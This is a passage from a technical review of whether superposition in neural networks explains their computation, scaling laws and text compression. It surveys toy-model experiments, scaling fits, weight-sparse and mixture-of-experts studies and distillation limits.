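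In this construction, superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the number of weights. The 100,000 small networks have 10 million weights per layer in total, and the large network uses 100 million to imitate them. If the small networks have nothing in common, the large network's parameters must contain enough bits to specify all of them, however it arranges its features.

A network that uses superposition has fewer weights than a fully connected layer with a million neurons and a million input dimensions, which would have a trillion. Nearly all of that layer's weights would be zero, though, and a file could list the 10 million nonzero ones compactly. Superposition therefore lets a narrow network make full use of its weights, but it doesn't shorten the description of what the network computes. A shorter description would require the small networks to share some structure, such as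 a rule that several of them use.

### What trained networks learn

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. A typical network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. It learned to compute the ANDs with some error. Every neuron responded to every input, unlike in the sparse construction described above. Each connection had one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest.

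For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups, according to whether each input's weight is positive or negative. The table uses a bias of 0.05 and leaves out the effect of other inputs.

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only *x* positive | Only *y* positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *x* only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| *y* only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
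| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. Other combinations of the four groups give the other logical functions of those inputs. The network used this method even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. But with ten or more active inputs, training started to produce cruder solutions, such as simply adding the two inputs. Each input and output had its own dimension, so the inputs and outputs were not in superposition.

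A simpler task led to a dispute. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a network without superposition could compute 50 of them and ignore the other 50 inputs. Its average squared error would be 1/6 for each ignored input and 0 for the others, or about 0.083 overall. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 of the ReLUs.

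Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network carried its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a shortcut added them to the output of the neurons. Each output therefore received a small mixture of the other inputs, which the neurons could partly correct. This is mathematically equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

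ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where the matrix *M* describes the mixture.

If the network had been computing all 100 ReLUs, it should still have beaten 0.083 without the mixture, but it didn't when the researchers set *M* to zero. A network trained with the mixture also immediately returned to the ordinary error when they continued its training without it. Making the mixture larger increased the advantage, up to a point. The researchers could not fully explain how the network worked, and Shi and colleagues note that the results come from single training runs. Still, the results make it unlikely that computation in superposition produced the better score.

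In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the measure of error. They removed the shortcut, so that the target was exactly the ReLU of each input, and made two inputs active on average. Under squared error, the network still handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well.

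The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily than squared error does. Suppose a network can have errors of either 0 and 1 on two inputs or 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and about 1.13 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring one input. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, which favours partly handling both. With every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, the network spread its errors evenly.

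They also worked out most of how the network does it. Each input strongly activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights nearly reverse the input weights, so they turn each set's activations back into the right output. To test this, they took the activations produced by one input and placed them on a second input's neurons. In every case, the strongest output was the second input's output.

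Given these sets, three numbers describe most of the network: the input weight for neurons in the set, the input weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the output weights. A network built from these numbers had 1.13 times the error of the trained network, compared with 28 times for one that ignored half the inputs. Sets that the researchers designed worked equally well if they overlapped little. But when only one input is active, the network outputs about 81 percent of the correct value, because a larger output would also add more error to the outputs for inactive inputs.

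This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the random sets of neurons resemble those in Hänni and colleagues' construction. It is weaker evidence that a network can do this when its inputs are also in superposition, because each input had its own dimension in the main experiment. When the researchers compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, the errors were less even than in the main experiment, though still far more even than under squared error. They didn't check whether this network used the same method.

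### From toy networks to language models

None of this work shows that a language model computes more functions than it has neurons. A linear probe might detect the AND of two features in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. To show that the model uses the AND, researchers would have to change the model's representation of it without changing the two original features, then check whether later layers respond as if the AND had changed.

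Hänni and colleagues mention indirect evidence that real networks compute in superposition, but they consider it weak. In GPT-2, small changes to an activation vector had little effect on the output, which would make sense if the model corrects small errors. A deep network computing in superposition would need to do this. The constructions also depend on features being sparse, and Hänni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are. Most of the constructions assume that features are either on or off, while features in a language model may vary in strength.

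The ReLU experiments also differ from language models in their training objective. Their networks reached opposite solutions depending on whether they minimised squared or fourth-power error. A language model minimises neither for its internal features, and an error in a feature matters only as far as it changes the probability the model gives the next token.

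## Whether superposition determines how well a language model compresses text

A language model's cross-entropy loss is its code length per token, so if superposition lowers the loss on new text, it also improves compression. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make the most direct case for a connection in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, where they argue that superposition is a central reason wider models have lower losses.

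The pattern they wanted to explain is a neural scaling law. As language models get wider, their loss falls roughly as

*L* = *L*₀ + *C*/*m*^*a*,

where *m* is the width and *L*₀, *C* and *a* are constants. If the exponent *a* is 1, doubling the width halves the second term. If it is 1/2, halving that term takes four times the width. *L*₀ includes the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of width can remove.

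### Weight decay as a dial

Liu and colleagues started from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which a narrow layer stores a list of feature values and a ReLU readout is trained to restore them. Their version has 1,000 features and layer widths from 10 to 100. Errors on all features count equally. The probability that feature *i* is active is proportional to 1/*i*^α. When α is 0, all features are equally common, and when α is 1, the tenth feature is active a tenth as often as the first. On average, one feature is active per input, and each active feature has a random value between 0 and 2.

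The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, to control how much superposition each network developed. When the weight decay was strong enough, the directions of the rarer features shrank to almost nothing, and the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions. Negative weight decay pushed every direction towards a length of 1, so every feature kept a direction and the directions had to overlap. The researchers could then compare networks with the same width and data but very different amounts of superposition.

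### When the network drops features

With little superposition, the network stores the most common features almost perfectly and ignores the rest. The loss is then approximately

4/3 × the summed frequency of the dropped features,

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. If the dropped features together are active 0.3 times per input, for example, the loss is about 0.4.

How fast this loss falls with width depends on how common the remaining features are. If α is greater than 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, the summed frequency of all features beyond the first *m* falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). With α = 1.5, halving the loss takes four times the width. Liu and colleagues summarise this as "power law in, power law out", since the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

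### When directions overlap

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The interference between two features is proportional to the overlap between their directions, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap.

The average squared overlap between random directions is 1/*m*. The squares of the *m* coordinates of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each is 1/*m* on average. If we choose the axes so that a given feature lies along the first, the direction's overlap with that feature is its first coordinate. The average squared overlap is therefore 0.01 at width 100 and 0.005 at width 200.

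Training spread the directions of the most common features more evenly than chance would, but their average squared overlap was still about 1/*m*, and the loss also fell roughly as 1/*m*. In larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the researchers tried three patterns of feature frequencies and found that the loss fell as a power of width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. With little superposition, the loss had followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

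This argument explains how the loss changes with width but not how large it is. At width 100, the squared overlaps of one feature with the 999 others add up to about 10. If that feature has the value 1, ignoring it would add only 1 to the loss. The ReLU and the biases must therefore remove most of the interference, and the argument assumes that the remaining interference also shrinks as 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve the model mathematically and relied on measurements instead.

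The rule did not hold when α was above about 1.5, meaning that a few features were far more common than the rest. The loss then fell faster than 1/*m*, with an exponent close to 2(α − 1). The researchers suggest that about *m*²/2 directions can have uniformly small overlaps, and that the most common features get them. The loss would then come mainly from the rarer features, whose summed frequency falls as 1/*m*^(2(α−1)). With α = 2, doubling the width would cut the loss to a quarter. In networks wide enough to give every feature one of these directions, the exponents still rose with α but were somewhat lower than 2(α − 1), so the explanation is only approximate.

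### Superposition lowers the loss, and interference is what remains

Guo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the loss of a toy-model network that represents every feature, which makes it possible to compare the two strategies. The table gives the total squared error per input when there are 10,000 equally common features and 50 are active on average.

| Width | Features per dimension | Loss if the network drops features | Loss with superposition |
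|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 8.8 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 53 | 4.4 |

At either width, superposition greatly reduces the loss compared with dropping features, which supports the proposed link, at least in the toy model. But the scaling law describes the effect of increasing the width. With superposition, the wider network has half the loss because its features have more room and interfere less. It has fewer features per dimension, and if it had as many dimensions as features, it would need no superposition. The scaling law therefore doesn't show that models compress text better because they use more superposition.

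Guo and colleagues also found that the loss falls as 1/*m* only above the critical width, where the network represents every feature. Below it, extra width helps only a little. It is unclear whether language models are above or below the critical width. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million latents in use, with fewer than 300 active on a typical token. If those were the true numbers of features, *k* log(*d*/*k*) would be about 3,200. The critical width is this figure times an unknown constant, so it could be larger or smaller than the width of a typical model.

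### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues tested their account on real models by examining the output head, the last step of a language model. The head is a matrix with one row of *m* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final activation vector by a token's row gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction.

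They analysed four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, all the rows were well above zero in length, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. The data were too noisy to fit a line, although The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reported that the overlaps shrink at "exactly" the predicted rate. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, in the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/*m*.

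The toy model minimises squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the final activation vector points exactly along the row of the correct token. Other tokens still get some probability, partly because their rows overlap with the correct one. For small overlaps, the loss can be written as a constant plus terms proportional to the overlaps and terms proportional to their squares. Summed over all tokens, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the remainder depends on correlations in the language, not on the width. The squares can't cancel, so the part of the loss that depends on width falls as 1/*m*. This argument also assumes that all the earlier layers work perfectly.

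The researchers then measured the models' losses on four collections of text. They fitted all the losses with a single exponent, a single coefficient *C*, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they calculated the exponent from published results. The loss of those models falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows with the width to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below 1.

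One weakness of the fit is that the four families use different tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer affects the whole loss per token, including the part that depends on width, so a separate constant for each family can't correct for the difference.

### The saving in bits

Suppose the part of a model's loss that depends on width is 0.4 nats per token. A nat, the unit of code length for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width multiplies this part by 0.53, which saves 0.19 nats, or about 0.27 bits, per token.

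For the 2 trillion tokens of training text in the earlier example, doubling the width at the same depth would shorten the 750-gigabyte code by about 67 gigabytes. But it would also roughly quadruple the size of the weights, from 14 gigabytes to 56, so a two-part code, which includes the weights, would be only about 25 gigabytes shorter. A second doubling would save another 36 gigabytes on the text but add 168 gigabytes of weights. So even if interference controls the loss, widening the model to reduce interference shortens the full description only up to a point.

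### What the match leaves open

The agreement between 0.91 and 1 is interesting but not enough to conclude that superposition determines how well language models compress text. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats tokens as features and measures only the output head, so it doesn't show what causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

The measurements of the head are also weaker evidence than they seem. Every model has a row for every token by design, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the rows must overlap whatever training does. Random rows would have an average squared overlap of 1/*m* too, so finding this value doesn't show that training arranged the rows to store features efficiently. Some overlap is useful. "Cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", as Liu and colleagues note, so it makes sense for a model to give them similar rows.

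The predictions also depend on what counts as a feature. If the features are tokens, the loss due to limited width should disappear once the width reaches the size of the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues accept that language may contain many more independent features than tokens, in which case this loss could keep falling beyond that width.

Wider models are usually also deeper, and the number of parameters grows roughly as depth × width². If the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grows as width^2.52, their depth must grow roughly as the square root of their width. The fitted exponent therefore combines the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the two effects may follow similar curves, or that the effect of width may be much larger.

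Finally, the researchers changed the amount of superposition at a fixed width only in the toy model, where the loss changed as a result. In these language models, they only compared different widths. They say the nGPT architecture, which keeps activation vectors and rows of weights at a fixed length, may perform better because it encourages superposition. But nGPT wasn't a test of that idea, and the fixed lengths could help for other reasons.

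### Other explanations of scaling

Most earlier theories trace scaling laws to the data. They assume that a network has many separate skills or features to learn, whose frequencies follow a power law, and that larger networks learn more of the rare ones. Marcus Hutter proposed a model of this kind. As in the toy model with little superposition, the scaling exponent depends on the data.

If the features are tokens, the evidence doesn't fit a network that simply drops the rare ones. With 50,000 tokens and α = 1, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by only about 18 percent, whereas an exponent of 0.91 means a reduction of 47 percent. But the features could instead be more abstract skills, and if their frequencies had α = 2, a network that dropped the rare ones would also have a loss that falls as 1/*m*.

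Averaging can produce the same exponent without superposition, so an exponent near 1 does not establish that a network uses superposition. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls in inverse proportion to their number. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Song and colleagues that predicts a 1/*m* loss for this reason, but consider it less relevant to language models because it applies to networks with more capacity than their task requires.

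*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements of text to predict how the loss falls as the amount of training data grows. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model gets more context. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two collections of text. It concerns data rather than width, so it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, but it explains one scaling law for language models without referring to superposition.

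Depth seems to follow its own scaling law. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that language models' loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The paper attributes this to averaging, since most layers make similar small changes to the activation vector and their errors partly cancel, but it can't rule out other mechanisms. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that this account doesn't explain why the layers are so similar, and that a rival theory, based on a simplified kind of network, derives the effect of depth from power laws in the data.

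### How much of the loss is due to width

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these effects in one formula:

*L* = *c*₁/τ^(1/3) + *c*₂/*m* + *c*₃/ℓ + *L*₀.

τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the training step sizes, and ℓ is the number of layers. Liu and Gore attribute the first term to softmax, the second to interference between features in superposition, and the third to averaging across layers. They propose that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that the data and design details affect only the coefficients *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃.

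The formula gives an estimate of how much interference matters. Increasing the width by 1 percent adds about twice as many parameters as increasing the depth by 1 percent. For a given number of parameters, the loss is therefore lowest when the width term is twice as large as the depth term. A similar calculation shows that, for a fixed amount of computing power, the loss is lowest when the training, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1.

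So in a model that makes the best use of its computing power, interference would account for a third of the loss that better training or a larger model could remove. If that removable loss were 0.6 nats per token, limited training would cause 0.3, interference 0.2 and limited depth 0.1. Doubling the width alone would save 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, per token. On these figures, superposition has a substantial effect on how well a model compresses text, but limited training has a larger one.

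Liu and Gore checked the formula against three families of models, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. They fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients and the constant, and the formula matched the data well. They say that earlier fits with free exponents also worked. However, they left out some undertrained Chinchilla models, and they acknowledge that the Pythia models cover only a narrow range of widths and depths. They can't separate the effects of width and depth in the Farseer models, because width is always proportional to depth in that family. Liu and Gore present the common exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Much of the work behind this hypothesis also came from their research group.

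If they are right, a design that made better use of superposition would lower *c*₂ without changing the exponent. Halving *c*₂ would save as many bits as doubling the width, without adding weights. This is probably the most practical version of the proposed link, but Liu and Gore don't yet know what determines the coefficient.

### Comparing models with the same number of parameters

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, varied the width and depth of small language models while keeping the number of parameters fixed. They trained models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. For each, they measured what they call gradient superposition, which is large when small changes in the model's input change its output a lot and when changes to different parts of the input have overlapping effects.

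Across all the shapes, models with more gradient superposition tended to have a higher loss, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was at least 0.95 at each size from 10 million parameters up, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. The results for the larger models fit the idea that interference raises the loss and that good designs keep interference low. But the measure combines the strength of the reactions with their overlap and doesn't count features, so a low value could mean that features interfere little or that the model represents fewer of them.

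The experiment also provides a rough test of Liu and Gore's formula, which implies that the best depth grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. With ten times as many parameters, the best model would have about 2.2 times as many layers. Sun and colleagues found that it had about 2.9 times as many. This doesn't refute the formula, because their models are very small and Liu and Gore expect it to hold only for large, well-trained ones.

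### Training speed

Superposition could also shorten a prequential code by making a model learn faster. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with another toy model. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which multiplies each of 1,024 feature values by a fixed number. In the superposition experiments, the student first projects the features into fewer dimensions, for example 512, along random directions that stay fixed throughout training.

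Without this squeeze, the student learned the features in order of frequency, and most of the loss came from rare features it hadn't learned yet. With one set of frequencies, the loss fell as *t*^(−0.09), where *t* is the training time, so training ten times as long would reduce it by only 19 percent. With the squeeze, the loss in the middle of training fell roughly as 1/*t* whatever the frequencies of the features. At that rate, training ten times as long would reduce it by 90 percent.

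Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the random directions, which mix common and rare features together. Each adjustment to the student's weights therefore helps with both, and the student learns all the features in parallel. The advantage is temporary, because a student with fewer dimensions than features can't match the teacher exactly. Its loss eventually stops falling, while the wider student's loss continues towards zero. Superposition could therefore shorten the prequential code for a short dataset, but the wider student would have the shorter code for a long enough one.

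The two students also differ in more than the amount of superposition, because only the squeezed student has a ReLU and biases. The exponent of 1 appears only when these are present, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why it is 1. As Shi and colleagues note, nobody has shown that superposition speeds up language model training in the same way.

The language models that Liu and Gore examined learn more slowly than this toy model. The part of the models' loss that training can remove falls as 1/τ^(1/3), so ten times the training reduces it by about 54 percent. Liu and Gore attribute that rate to softmax, which the toy model doesn't use. On their account, superposition affects the loss a language model ends up with, but not how quickly training reaches it.

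## Observations that would confirm or refute the link

The proposed link can mean three things, and an observation that refutes one may not refute the others. The strongest claim, **identity**, is that superposition and compression are the same quantity, so networks with more of one have more of the other. A weaker claim, **necessity**, is that a model without superposition can't compress text as well as language models do. The weakest, **contribution**, is only that superposition is one of the things that help a model compress text.

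| Version | Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Networks with the same degree of superposition have the same code length for the same data | The code length changes while superposition stays the same, or the reverse |
| Necessity | A model without superposition needs more bits per character than an ordinary model of the same size and training budget | A model without superposition needs no more bits per character than the best ordinary model of the same size and budget |
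| Contribution | If nothing else changes, more superposition lowers bits per character over some range | More superposition never lowers bits per character |

A claim that superposition is necessary has to specify the model's size and budget, because a wide enough layer could give every feature its own dimension. All three versions of the link concern text the model hasn't trained on, since a model can memorise its training text. Because the link is about the compression that makes models capable, a full test has to include new tasks as well as new text. If superposition shortened the code without changing task scores, it would explain compression but not ability.

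### Same superposition, different losses

The claim that compression and superposition are the same thing is the easiest version of the link to test, and it already fails in toy models. When Guo and colleagues widened a network with 10,000 features, the number of features it represented per dimension rose to a peak near the critical width and then fell, while the loss fell throughout. Two networks on opposite sides of the peak can therefore represent the same number of features per dimension, even though the wider one has a lower loss. This loss is a squared error rather than a number of bits, so the result doesn't directly apply to text.

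A network can also use superposition without learning anything general. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited datasets instead of the endless supply of new examples used in the original work. According to Anthropic's summary, the network either overfits and stores individual training examples in superposition, or generalises and stores features in superposition, depending on the size of the dataset. Between these two regimes, the researchers observed double descent, in which performance on new data gets worse before it improves again.

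Memorised examples suit superposition well. If a training set has eight examples, a layer of width 2 can place them 45 degrees apart on a circle. When one example comes up, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along its neighbours' directions are about 0.71. Subtracting 0.75 and applying a ReLU leaves only the reading for the right example. Combinations cause no errors because no two examples ever occur together. A LessWrong discussion of the work, *paper superposition memorization and double descent*, similarly notes that a feature marking a single data point is as sparse as a feature can be. A new example has no direction of its own on the circle, so the network can only restore it as one or more of the old ones.

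Storing eight examples in two dimensions takes a lot of superposition, but it saves bits only if the same examples come up again. A defender of the identity claim could reply that only general features should count, but then the code length depends on what the network stores as well as on superposition. According to the discussion on LessWrong, memorised examples and general features occurred together in an extension by Adam Jermyn where some of the data repeated, so a count of features would mix the two.

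### Models built to have less superposition

To test whether superposition is necessary, researchers need a language model with little or none of it, and such models are hard to make. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an early attempt that replaced the usual nonlinearity with one called the softmax linear unit. More neurons then responded to only one feature each, but others became harder to interpret. The change may have moved superposition into those neurons without reducing it overall.

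Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained models to predict Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons.

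The OpenAI researchers measured how tangled a model was with 20 tasks in which it had to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss below a target, and froze the removed parts at their average activation. The part left in the sparse models was about a sixteenth the size of the part left in ordinary, or dense, models with similar pretraining loss. One sparse model could close strings almost perfectly with nine connections.

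The price was high. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability. At face value this supports necessity, or at least suggests that a model with less superposition is far more expensive. But several other things could raise the cost:

- If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the software still processes the zeros, it does 1,000 times as many multiplications as it needs to.
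- The training method left many neurons that never activated.
- The researchers also forced about three quarters of the activations in many parts of the model to zero, and found that too much of this made the results worse.

The models also had some superposition. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several neurons that took part in other tasks too. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may help a model, or that much wider sparse models would get rid of it.

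Two further results from the same study point in opposite directions. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller, so less tangling went with better compression. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but the circuits generally got larger. Neither comparison changes superposition alone. The wider model, for instance, has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, so specifying those positions takes more bits. Specifying which 10 million weights out of 10 billion are nonzero takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the bits for its value. Two models with the same number of nonzero weights can therefore have quite different description lengths.

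Mixture-of-experts models allow another test. A **mixture-of-experts** layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Features in different experts can't interfere unless both experts are active, so one would expect less superposition.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in the toy model with 100 features. A dense network had 20 dimensions, and the other networks divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, so all had about the same number of parameters. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts represented fewer. The dense network also had the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08.

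The dense network had the most superposition and the lowest loss, which looks like support for contribution. But among the mixture-of-experts networks, those with more experts had less superposition and a lower loss, closer to the dense network's. The comparison with the dense network is also seriously confounded, because that network used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the router made only 4 or 5 available at a time. That difference alone could explain the mixture-of-experts networks' higher loss.

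Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each one from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score. In dense models, a single neuron usually did much worse, but the gap shrank as the classifiers used more neurons.

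The effect was stronger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent, gave clearer results than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 percent. Total size doesn't seem to explain this, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for each token, also scored well above a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

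However, the design favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the score of the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and the best of many scores will be high partly by luck when each is based on few tokens. If a model uses 6 percent of its experts for each token, an average expert receives about 300 of the 5,000 tokens collected for a concept, and only a quarter of those, about 75, were for testing.

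The study also measured polysemantic neurons, which can occur without any overlap between features, and it didn't compare the models' code lengths. Even if experts do have less superposition, that would be evidence against superposition being necessary only if mixture-of-experts models matched the bits per character of dense models with the same total number of parameters. Herbst and colleagues matched most of their pairs by active parameters, so the mixture-of-experts models in those pairs had more parameters in total.

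### Interference as a cost

Researchers can test contribution without removing all superposition, because it concerns smaller changes. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) reduced interference in small networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. In their simplest experiment, a network receives 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four, and must answer yes if all four inputs in any group are yes. The researchers call each group a clause and treat it as one feature.

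The researchers first trained a network with 8 neurons, then split each neuron in two and divided its input connections between the halves. Splitting duplicates the output weights, so they deleted the smallest weights to bring the total back down. In one version they kept the four inputs of each clause together, and in another they divided the inputs at random. They then trained the original and both split versions further.

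| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7 |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7 |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4 |

The random split brought about half the improvement of the split by clause. Splitting at random helps because two clauses can interfere in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it, and by the paper's approximate formula, doubling the number of neurons this way reduces the expected number of such collisions by a factor of 128. But a random split can also separate the inputs of a single clause. If each neuron's 32 inputs are divided in half at random, there is about a 43 percent chance that no neuron receives all four inputs of a given clause, which may be why random splits did worse.

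Across networks with different numbers of neurons and clauses, the features overlapped less after the neurons were split, and accuracy improved most where the overlap fell most. Kong and colleagues also improved several image classifiers in the same way. In these classifiers, random splits did about as well as splits based on groups of related inputs, although the researchers suspect their grouping method didn't find the true features. The gains were largest in narrow networks. A classifier with 32 neurons, each split into four, matched an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

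The split networks have more neurons and can therefore compute more functions, which confounds the comparison. To control for this, Kong and colleagues tested networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, but let the split neurons share inputs. These networks generally did worse, so extra neurons alone don't account for the gains. Splitting by clause has a different problem, because it gives the network information about the solution.

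The experiment also doesn't quite test the case that matters for the link, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network in the table had eight neurons for eight clauses, and one neuron can detect a clause by computing ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 3). The original network could therefore have solved the task without any overlap, but training didn't find that solution. The result shows that interference can lower accuracy, but not whether representing more features than dimensions helps or hurts a network. Kong and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than code length, and didn't test text or transformers.

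*Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a related study of image networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. Hollard and colleagues found that some designs with narrow layers increased interference and limited accuracy, and that a design with less interference improved results at the same size. Both studies fit the view that superposition helps by making room for more features but also does harm by causing interference. They contradict only the simpler view that more overlap is always better.

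If superposition has a limit, a network that is too narrow should lose features in a predictable way. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, apply this idea to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Suppose each of the teacher's features is active on a share *p* of inputs. By their theorem, a student of width *m* can represent at most

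*m* / (*p* ln(1/*p*))

of them. It keeps the most important ones, and the loss is at least the combined importance of the rest, each weighted by its average squared activation. The theorem assumes that features are sparse, that the student chooses which ones to keep in the best possible way, and that its width is the main bottleneck.

With *k* = *pd* features active on average, the width needed for all *d* features is *k* ln(*d*/*k*). This is the familiar width from compressed sensing with its unknown constant set to 1. Sarkar and Deka's formula predicted the toy model's losses quite well across 48 combinations of size and sparsity, with a correlation of 0.93. But they call it a lower limit in the theorem and an upper limit when they discuss these results, where it tended to overestimate the losses.

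A test on language models used Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024, as the teacher. Sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents were trained on three of its layers. In the middle layer, 28,665 latents were in use and about 218 were active at a time, which gives a critical width of 1,065. Five students with the same depth as the teacher were then trained.

| Width of student | Parameters, millions | Features lost, by the formula | Loss, nats per token |
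|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka scaled and shifted the predicted losses using two fitted constants. The adjusted predictions accounted for 99.3 percent of the variation in these five figures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of parameters rises more than twentyfold from the narrowest student to the widest, and ordinary scaling would also lower the loss. A power law that uses width and not features accounted for 99.8 percent, though it has one more constant.

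The last row casts doubt on whether the figures are minimum losses, because a student with the teacher's width and depth could copy the teacher exactly and have zero loss. The researchers attribute the 0.586 nats to the architecture, but short training could also explain it, since each student was trained on only about 0.5 billion tokens. When they trained the narrowest student for a third longer, its loss fell by another 2.8 percent.

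Sarkar and Deka also checked whether students still represented six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about sport. Even the narrowest student did, and accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka conclude that this student lost thousands of finer features that each matter little, but they didn't test for those features individually.

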